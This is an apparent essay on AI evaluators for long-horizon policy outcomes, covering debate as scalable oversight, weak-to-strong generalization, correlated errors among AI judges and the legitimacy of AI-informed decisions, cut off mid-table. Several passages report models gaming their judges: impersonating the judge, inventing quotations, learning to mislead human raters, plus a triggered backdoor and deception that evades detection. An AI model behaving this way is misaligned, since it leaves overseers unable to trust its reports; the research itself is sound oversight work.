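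Some of debate's advantage came from the debaters' access to the story, since they could quote decisive passages that the judge hadn't seen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But that consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy a weak baseline. When judges could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

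### Results with newer models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 507 people on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, using up to 100 words a turn.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
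|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, but they were still often wrong, and random guessing would have given 50%. Most of the AI judges gained little or nothing, though the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this is no evidence that they understood the wider topic better (p = 1.0).

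*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found a similar benefit for claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. AI judges given the profiles of particular people were more accurate than the people themselves, at 78.5%.

#### Whether truth has an advantage

Debate should favour honesty only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed conversations with language models and found that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who began with low confidence. False claims were less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. An official judging an unfamiliar long-run cost would probably start unsure, so true claims might have little advantage.

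Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could change verdicts when the evidence stayed the same. They had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used one of four manipulative styles: jargon, padding, fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever suspect it accused, though none of the styles had a significant effect on its own. The real effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

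#### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on coding and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

In three of the five pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might give an input that makes a program fail, which the judge can trace through the code. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less after seeing a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, it would be sensible to test whether it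 is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less work.

#### Training with a critic

Developers also want to use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, where a model has many chances to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics using verdicts from a weaker judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge had no critic and 74.7% when it had one. Training on the answer key instead gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the answer key.

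The critic also made training more stable, keeping accuracy near its peak. Without it, the model learned to insert text impersonating the judge, and accuracy eventually fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Developers without an answer key would not see this decline, so they could not tell when to stop training.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, though some real flaws take more words to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations. Giving the solver a chance to reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

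Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that choosing the solution a judge rated highest could lower accuracy on coding problems. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting stronger critiques produced no clear further gain. The main analysis covered only 28 questions across coding, logic and mathematics.

### When an honest debater can win

An honest debater can lose if exposing a lie takes too much work. In 2020 Beth Barnes described *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater splits a false claim into many parts, only one of which is wrong, and neither side can find the wrong one with a practical amount of effort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes addressing this by having the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the false one.

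*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out when an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of effort. In its example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it, and she claims that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob then has at least a 26% chance of finding a false claim if he checks one of the 66 at random, and about a 96% chance if he checks ten.

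If Alice claims that only 50 papers support her, a single false claim could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he shows that it is.

They measure sensitivity by a number ρ, chosen so that Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim when Alice is lying. It is about 4 when she claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. If every claim has to be split again, through d layers, then

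chance of catching a lie in one run ≥ 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three layers, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so 200 runs would catch one about 96% of the time. A person judges one small claim at the end of each run, or 200 in total. If each claim splits into 99, judging every claim at the bottom layer would mean judging about 970,000. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions about human judgement.

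The proof assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, which they often couldn't do for claims about the 2040s. It also covers only questions that have a sufficiently robust argument. A long-run forecast may instead depend on a chain of assumptions, such as that enough teachers will stay, pupils will keep what they learn, and employers will still value it. If the conclusion needs all 20 assumptions in such a chain, ρ is 20, and three layers of such chains would raise ρ^d from 64 to 8,000. An honest forecaster whose only argument was this fragile could lose the debate even if the forecast was right.

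### Questions without an answer key

These experiments, like the tests of peer prediction between language models, needed a hidden correct answer, such as the culprit in a detective story or the result of running a program. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks they need this kind of help with, so it is hard to verify that the help works.

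How far the results carry over depends on why the judges improved. Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on quotations from a story, and Elasky and colleagues' judges could check a critic's claims against the problem. The pension dispute is similar, because a published valuation settles it. No document can settle a dispute about how many teachers will resign over the next 20 years, and a judge who can't check either side may choose the more persuasive one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find it much harder to distinguish sound arguments from merely plausible ones in subjective areas.

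People's own knowledge can also make a method look better than it is. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people answered more accurately when talking to an unreliable chatbot than they or the chatbot did alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they talked to the chatbot for more than one turn. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the chatbot's when they didn't, which would not help when nobody knows the answer.

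Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test with 192 people, using questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

Proponents of debate reply that checkable questions are the right place to start. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training can't help there, it almost certainly won't help on fuzzier questions, and it plans to move towards questions that are harder to verify. Proponents can also point out that a debate needs only judges who can settle the small claims it ends with, not an answer key for the whole question. This is a good reason to keep testing debate and to prefer it to a single unchallenged adviser, but a much weaker reason to trust the verdict when the small claims are themselves guesses about the future.

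To test debate in conditions closer to its intended use, researchers could take complete policy briefs, delete all mention of a serious drawback from half of them, and ask judges, with and without a debate, whether anything important is missing. The researchers would know the right answers because they had made the gaps themselves, but for the same reason the test could cover only drawbacks that analysts already know to look for.

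## The circularity argument, premise by premise

Christiano expected people to notice when a proxy failed and to repair it. For example, if police forces lower reported crime by discouraging victims from reporting it, a government can survey households instead. He thought such repairs would work for a while. But as systems became more complex, designing the repairs would become too hard for human reasoning and would also require trial and error. Trial and error needs a score, so the people repairing the proxy would again rely on something easy to measure.

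A commenter on his post imagined an AI system whose goal is to reduce crime. It makes the crime report form longer, so that fewer victims finish it. People soon notice and forbid the trick. The commenter found this reassuring, because the system would need many patches before it found a method nobody noticed. But each patch removes only a trick that people can see. If officials judge a patch by whether complaints about the figures stop, the system will tend to end up with a trick that nobody complains about.

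The circularity objection applies this reasoning to AI evaluators. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI evaluators acquire their standards from the signals in their training.
2. Those signals are mostly checkable ones.
3. The resulting standards undervalue whatever is hard to check.
4. Nobody can detect this, because detecting it would require the missing measurement.
5. AI evaluation therefore leaves the measurement gap open, or hides it.

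### Where evaluators get their standards

Premise 1 is hard to dispute if "training" includes everything that shaped the model. But most language models begin by learning to predict human writing, which makes premise 2 less secure. Each prediction is easy to check against the next word in the text, but the text is often about things that are hard to check, as in memoirs by people who regret their careers or historians' arguments about whether a reform did more harm than good. Learning to predict such text can teach a model standards for things that nobody can check. For example, to predict the next sentence of an obituary, a model has to learn something about what people admire in a life.

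This helps evaluators less than it might seem to, because people write about the effects they notice, and few families write about what a preschool did for them 40 years earlier. A model that has learned many standards also doesn't necessarily apply the best ones. It can continue a careful historian's review or a salesman's brochure, and its later training affects which its verdicts resemble.

Some of that later training does rely on automatic checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five areas where these checks are available: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that a database can answer, and games. It does not list policy or personal advice. But developers also train models on people's preferences, and a rater can prefer an answer because it seems kind or wise. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward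 model and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended. With automatic checks, improvement levelled off however open-ended the prompts were.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong if "checkable" means that a program can verify the signal. The weaker claim that the signals are mostly *quick* is more plausible. A rater can reward wisdom, but has to judge it from a few minutes of reading, before anyone has acted on the advice.

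### Learning to look right

If raters judge answers by how they look, training may teach a model to make its answers look right rather than be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer. The reward for the story answers came from models of human judgement. The reward for the programs came from passing the two simplest tests of each one, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests of their own.

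People then judged the models' work, with three minutes for each story answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stories, reward model built for the task** | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
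| **Stories, general reward model** | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programs** | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward, rather than training in general, made the wrong answers more misleading.

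The story results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they had no way to identify correct answers. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

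Chandna and colleagues gave both of them the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, the model learned little and its accuracy stayed close to random guessing, although it no longer fell as reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how often that happens in practice.

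Their criticism makes the experiment less relevant to ordinary training, where raters can usually check something, but more relevant to long-horizon outcomes. Someone rating a forecast of preschool pupils' earnings at 30 doesn't know the outcome, much as the reward model never saw the story, and the forecaster doesn't know it either. The two studies suggest that training keeps a model's answers tied to the truth when both the model and its judge have access to it, but not when neither does. They therefore support premise 3 for some questions but not all.

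### Whether good judgement carries over

Premise 3 would also fail if a model could learn good standards from cases people can check and apply them to cases people can't. Researchers have studied two versions of this possibility. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. In *easy-to-hard generalization*, a model learns from easy problems and is then tested on hard ones.

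In the best-known weak-to-strong experiment, from 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, even though it was trained to copy the weaker model's labels.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran similar experiments with 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 tasks. The average results were:

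| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on the true answers | 86.3% |

The students became more accurate than their supervisors, but closed slightly less than half the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and the accuracy the students would have reached with true answers. They gained more on tasks where their own mistakes had differed from the supervisor's.

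How much a student can improve on its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor labels preschool programmes as good or bad, and gets one in five wrong through carelessness. A capable student can learn the rule she mostly follows and apply it more consistently. But if she never considers children's friendships, nothing in her labels shows that friendships matter, and a student that learns her rule perfectly will ignore them too. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, where the student can filter out its supervisor's random noise but the supervisor's blind spots still limit how well it can do.

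The circularity objection is about blind spots, so weak-to-strong training may help least where evaluators most need it. However, a student model trained on a great deal of human writing may already have learned that friendships matter, and so may not copy everything in its supervisor's labels. Goel and colleagues tested students on questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true answers got right. Students trained on the supervisor's labels still answered 71.9% of these correctly. This is encouraging, but the labels came from ordinary tasks where the supervisor was right most of the time. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that when conditions change, confident but wrong labels can badly disrupt a student's learning.

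Newer results on easy-to-hard generalization are also mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, and found that training at one level helped less the further the test level was from it. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy planning problems did improve performance on harder ones. But when the researchers presented the same procedures in a different form, the usual training methods hardly improved performance and sometimes made it worse. A two-stage training method worked much better.

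In these studies, a hard problem is usually one that has more steps or that fewer models can solve, but it still has the same kind of answer as an easy one. Going from a five-step plan to a ten-step plan is a smaller change than going from "did test scores rise?" to "did these children live good lives?" The failure to carry over between two forms of the same procedure is therefore a bad sign for value judgements, though only indirect evidence about them.

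### Ways to detect the bias

Premise 4 is false for late outcomes, because the missing measurement eventually becomes available. But governments may have relied on an evaluator for ten years before anyone discovers its errors.

#### Cases held back from training

A quicker test would use old decisions whose results researchers know but the model has never seen. A statistics agency could link records of old programmes to participants' later earnings and keep the results unpublished. The model would receive only what officials knew at the time of the decision.

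Such a test needs fewer cases than one might expect. If an evaluator is right about the early results of 100 programmes 80% of the time, and about the late results of another 100 only 65% of the time, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But lower accuracy on late outcomes wouldn't prove a bias, since the distant future is harder for everyone to predict. There are two better signs:

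- The evaluator's confidence stays the same while its accuracy falls.
- Its errors lean one way among programmes that looked alike at the start. For example, it might consistently underestimate later earnings for programmes that improved children's health but not their test scores.

Researchers need to group the programmes by what officials knew at the time, because if they looked only at programmes that turned out unusually well, even a perfect forecaster would seem to have underrated them.

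The unpublished programmes must also resemble the ones that governments want to evaluate.

#### Planted flaws

When an outcome has no agreed measurement, there are no recorded right answers to check an evaluator against, but researchers can still test it by deliberately damaging a good answer. In the proposed test of debate, for example, they would delete a drawback from a policy brief. If the evaluator misses the omission, the researchers have found a weakness in it without measuring how good the brief is overall.

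Success on such a test is much harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether its output is flawed. Earlier researchers had tested this method on a model deliberately trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. Given one bad output and one good one, their probe rated the bad one as more likely to be flawed 99.3% of the time. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the errors that Wen and colleagues' model had learned without anyone intending it.

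Using planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain can give too low a number if real flaws are harder to find. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of the planted flaws in a set of reports and also finds 18 real ones. If it catches real flaws at the same rate, the reports contained about 20, and about two remain. If it catches 30% of the real flaws, the reports contained about 60, and about 42 remain.

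#### Random audits

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky describes a related problem in testing whether an AI system is deceptive. If developers change its training and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest, or it may have become better at predicting when they would catch it. One of his suggestions is a random audit, like the occasional checks that can keep human evaluators honest. The system gets an extra penalty if careful checking shows it gave a wrong answer people would otherwise have believed.

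An AI evaluator could undervalue friendships without deceiving anyone, but audits would help in the same way. They can reveal whatever people would discover with more time, including some omissions from a policy report, but not a consideration that the auditors would also overlook.

Premise 4 is therefore wrong about late outcomes, provided someone collects the records. It is partly right about outcomes with no agreed measurement. Researchers can find particular blind spots they think to look for, but they can't measure how much the evaluator's standards miss in total.

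### Shared error

An official who cannot check a verdict may ask several AI evaluators and trust them if they agree. How strong their agreement is as evidence depends on their *shared error*, the part of their mistakes that they have in common.

Suppose n judges estimate how much good a programme did. Each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. Then

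standard deviation of the average's error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging shrinks the second term, which comes from the judges' separate mistakes, but doesn't change the first. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, ten judges give √(0.6 + 0.04) = 0.8. If their errors were independent, the result would be about 0.32. The result can't fall below √0.6, about 0.77, however many judges the official adds.

The same idea gives an *effective number* of judges, meaning how many independent ones would be as informative as the average of the group:

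effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For ten judges with ρ = 0.6, it is 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

#### How much error models share

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers compare their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy.

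An AI judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, and it can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. If this carries over to policy, an AI evaluator might give too little credit to an analysis that notices something the evaluator would have missed.

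Three papers from 2026 measured the correlation among judges: *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli), and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The effective number in the table's first row comes from applying the formula to ten votes.

| Judges | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One small model (Qwen3) voting ten times | 0.94 to 0.97 | About 1 |
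| Five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 out of 10 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 out of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 1.4 out of 3 |

The last row is especially discouraging because its three judges come from different companies and are the most accurate in the table. On one benchmark they were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models had found each question, since questions that are harder for everyone could produce a correlation without any common bias. The correlation among frontier judges hardly changed.

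In Kohli's study, the nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Those unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right about 99.99% of the time if the judges had made their mistakes independently. The panel as a whole did not outperform its best member by more than chance could explain.

Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat, but an official gains from a judge that makes different mistakes only if it doesn't make too many of them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second benchmark, the mixed panel did better,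 with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

It isn't clear why the best models share so many errors. One possible explanation, in line with the circularity objection, is that they were trained with similar rewards. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training three small models further with reinforcement learning, and the correlation of their errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. This doesn't rule out the explanation for frontier models, whose training is far more extensive.

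Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate how much error a group of judges shares. For late outcomes, an official could do this with held-back cases. For outcomes with no agreed measurement, she could see how often the judges agree but not how often they are wrong together. If ten judges all say that a programme helped its pupils live good lives, they may be right, or they may all have overlooked the same thing.

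### A strong version and a weak version

The strong version of the circularity objection is that AI evaluation can't help with long-horizon or hard-to-measure outcomes. The weak version is that it helps less where checks are rarer, but people's confidence in it rises just as much.

As a general claim, the strong version is false for late outcomes. Students can outperform weak supervisors, and in Vivalt's test, language models forecast the effects of new programmes better than simple baselines did. Those effects were mostly short-run, but the objection gives no reason why useful skill should disappear completely for effects after some later date. For outcomes with no agreed measurement, the strong version is unproven. An AI system could point out that a report ignores children's friendships, and a reader could see that the omission matters without being able to measure friendship.

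Carl Shulman was more optimistic in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and to undo much of the damage from systems that maximise clicks. Each round of repair would make the next one easier. This could happen if each round brought in new information, such as the results of held-back cases. If every round relied on the same quick ratings, the evaluators could instead get better at satisfying those ratings.

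Even if AI evaluation helps, the gap will widen if AI helps more with easy-to-measure goals. So the conclusion that AI leaves the gap open could be true even though the strong version is false.

The weak version's claim about confidence has some support. Training Wen and colleagues' model led evaluators to mark more of its wrong story answers as correct with 100% confidence. A unanimous panel also looks equally impressive whether or not its members are independent. However, the models in Vivalt's test generally gave wider ranges when their errors were larger, so the width of a range was some guide to its accuracy. But that result was for short-run effects, and an official may ignore the ranges.

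#### The same problem in human experts

Human experts learn from incomplete feedback too. A head teacher finds out every summer how her pupils did in their exams, but almost never how they are doing at 40. A hospital doctor hears more from patients who come back than from those who go elsewhere. Experts also base their standards partly on signals that arrive quickly, and may not know what they are missing. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field didn't make people better at forecasting its experiments. If the four premises showed that AI evaluators were useless, they would show much the same about people, which is a good reason to doubt the strong version of the argument.

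The comparison doesn't make the two equally trustworthy. People's mistakes seem to be more independent. Kohli reports an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators across three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI judges, though the annotators had an advantage because the majority view of 100 of them served as the correct answer. A blind spot in one popular model could also affect thousands of decisions at once, while a head teacher's affects one school. And a single training run can try 61,000 answers on a reward model and find the ones it overrates, which nobody can do with a human expert.

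AI evaluators are much easier to test than human experts. Researchers can give a model the same case twice with one detail changed, and it won't remember the first attempt. They can also run it on hundreds of held-back cases in an afternoon, which would take a panel of experts months.

Only the weak version of the argument holds up, and one half of it is better supported than the other. There is good reason to expect AI evaluators to help less where checks are rarer, because training provides fewer corrections and shared errors are harder to find. It is less certain that confidence will rise just as much. Testing evaluators on held-back cases could show whether they become less confident as their accuracy falls, but only for outcomes that someone eventually records.

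## Who may let AI judge public outcomes

Suppose a government tests an AI evaluator on hundreds of old programmes whose results were withheld from it. The evaluator judges correctly whether a programme worked in 85% of cases, compared with 65% for experienced officials. The test measures *accuracy*, or how often the verdicts match what happened. *Legitimacy* is the separate question of whether anyone has the right to use those verdicts to impose decisions on people who disagree. Even with this accuracy, it isn't obvious that the company that owns the evaluator, or a minister who relies on it, would have the right to close someone's school.

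### From knowing better to being in charge

Some philosophers think the right to rule depends on results. Richard Arneson argues that no form of government is justified unless it produces better results than the alternatives. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that ignorant voters wrong the people they govern, just as jurors wrong a defendant when they convict him without considering the evidence.

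David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), breaks the case for expert rule into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on how anyone voted.
2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
3. Their knowledge entitles them to rule the rest.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two, but he rejects the third. He thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that any group of experts has biases nobody has identified. Brennan's jury example doesn't refute this, because although a careless jury's verdict shouldn't stand, a spectator who followed the evidence closely still has no authority to pass sentence.

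Estlund's reply is weaker against an evaluator with a long public record of predicting late outcomes, such as earnings at 30, because it is harder to reasonably deny that the system predicts them well. No such record can exist for whether people live good lives. Ignoring an evaluator far more accurate than officials would also do real harm. The reply therefore supports leaving the final decision to people but doesn't justify their ignoring good advice.

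John Danaher extended Estlund's argument to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He worries that public decisions will come to depend on systems whose reasoning citizens can't follow, leaving them little chance to take part. He considers resisting such systems and finding ways for people to keep up with them, and doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things we value. Few citizens understand a finance ministry's economic models either, but they can question the minister who relies on those models, and other economists can explain where the models go wrong.

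Other accounts focus on what governments owe the people who lose an argument. John Rawls held that on fundamental political questions, officials should give reasons that citizens with different moral and religious views could accept. Philip Pettit argues that people must also be able to contest decisions effectively. A citizen can contest the claim that reoffending fell in only four of the 30 towns that tried a programme, because she can check the towns, but a model's score of 0.3 alone gives her nothing to contest. An evaluator's own explanation may not be enough, since the reasons a language-model judge states can omit cues that influenced its verdict.

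### Values for voters, facts for machines

A popular defence of AI evaluators is that voters should choose society's goals and leave experts or machines to work out how to reach them. Hanson's futarchy divides the work this way, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a version of this division. On this view, an AI evaluator takes no power from voters because it only answers factual questions.

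Suppose a reform would halve sewage spills but add £60 a year to each household's water bill, and everyone accepts this forecast. Let w be the amount that a household should pay each year for a 10% cut in spills. The reform is worthwhile if

5w > 60,

which means that w must be more than £12. An official who sets w at £10 will reject the reform, and one who sets it at £15 will approve it. More accurate forecasts would not settle their dispute, because they disagree only about w.

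Voters could choose w themselves, but a realistic measure would contain many such numbers, including how much worse a spill is near a beach and how much extra weight to give poor households' bills. Few voters would see these numbers, so whoever set them would have much of the power meant for voters.

People also don't separate goals from methods as neatly as the defence requires. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, asked people which outcome mattered most to them. Of the 1,616 who answered, 43% chose a better water environment and 9% chose limiting increases in bills. Among those who chose "other" and explained why, the most common theme was nationalisation. That is a method if someone wants it for the sake of cleaner rivers, but a goal if they think nobody should profit from water. Officials who sent only the factual questions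 to a machine would have to decide whether to treat nationalisation as a method or a goal.

The defence works better when people already agree on a simple measure, as when a hospital tests which of two reminder letters leads to fewer missed appointments.

### Four roles for an AI evaluator

How much legitimacy an evaluator needs depends on what it does. Suppose a city is deciding whether to keep a programme for young offenders.

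| Role | What the AI system does | What the role requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Summarising evidence** | Condenses 40 studies of the programme | Access to the original studies, and tests for omissions as well as errors |
| **Advising** | Recommends ending the programme | A published record on similar cases, openly stated value judgements, and advice from other sources |
| **Setting a default** | Ends the programme unless an official justifies keeping it | Elected representatives' approval of the measure, officials with time to disagree, and a public right to challenge the result |
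| **Deciding** | Ends the programme | All of the above, plus an agreed outcome, a decision that people can reverse, and an appeal to someone with the power to do so |

A default can come close to a decision in practice, because an official who rejects it has to write a justification and will take the blame if the programme fails, while accepting it takes no work. The city could reduce this pressure by requiring reasons for either choice and by having officials record their own view before they see the AI system's verdict.

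The last role is unsuitable for outcomes with no agreed measure, because the system would have to choose one as well as apply it.

### The Habermas Machine

Two well-documented AI systems do something that comes before judging whether a policy worked, which is to interpret what people want from it. The first is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. It works as follows:

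1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements intended to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick a winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements.
4. The members rank the statements and write criticisms of their favourite.
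5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, which the members rank before choosing between the best original and the best revision.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to write a competing statement, with a bonus for winning. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system beats a skilled mediator.

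Groups also became less divided. In the first of three main sets of groups, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

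Minorities made up 29% of members on average. They had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. According to the paper's summary, outside judges rated the AI's statements higher for perceived fairness, but the detailed results show no significant difference between AI and human statements in whether they were fair summaries or included the minority view.

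Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group that was wrong about how prison affects crime could agree on a statement that repeated the mistake. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system is meant for people who are already informed.

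The system does give its users real control, because they write the opinions, criticise the drafts and vote on the results. But their approval gives a statement no authority over anyone who wasn't there. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the kind of free communication that Habermas valued. The system might reduce this conflict by reporting disagreements too, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) includes among the possible meanings of common ground.

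*Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate for people, because reading and writing take up so much of people's time. Many more people could then have a representative, but this would remove much of the participation that Danaher wants to protect.

### The Consult tool

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help officials analyse the responses. The tool drafts a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to each response.

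The evaluations compare the tool's themes with reviewers' themes using an *F1 score*, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

where recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found, and precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose. If a reviewer chooses themes A, B and C and the tool chooses A and B, recall is 2/3, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The average scores in three consultations were:

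| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Cosmetic procedures in Scotland** | 0.76 | Not measured |
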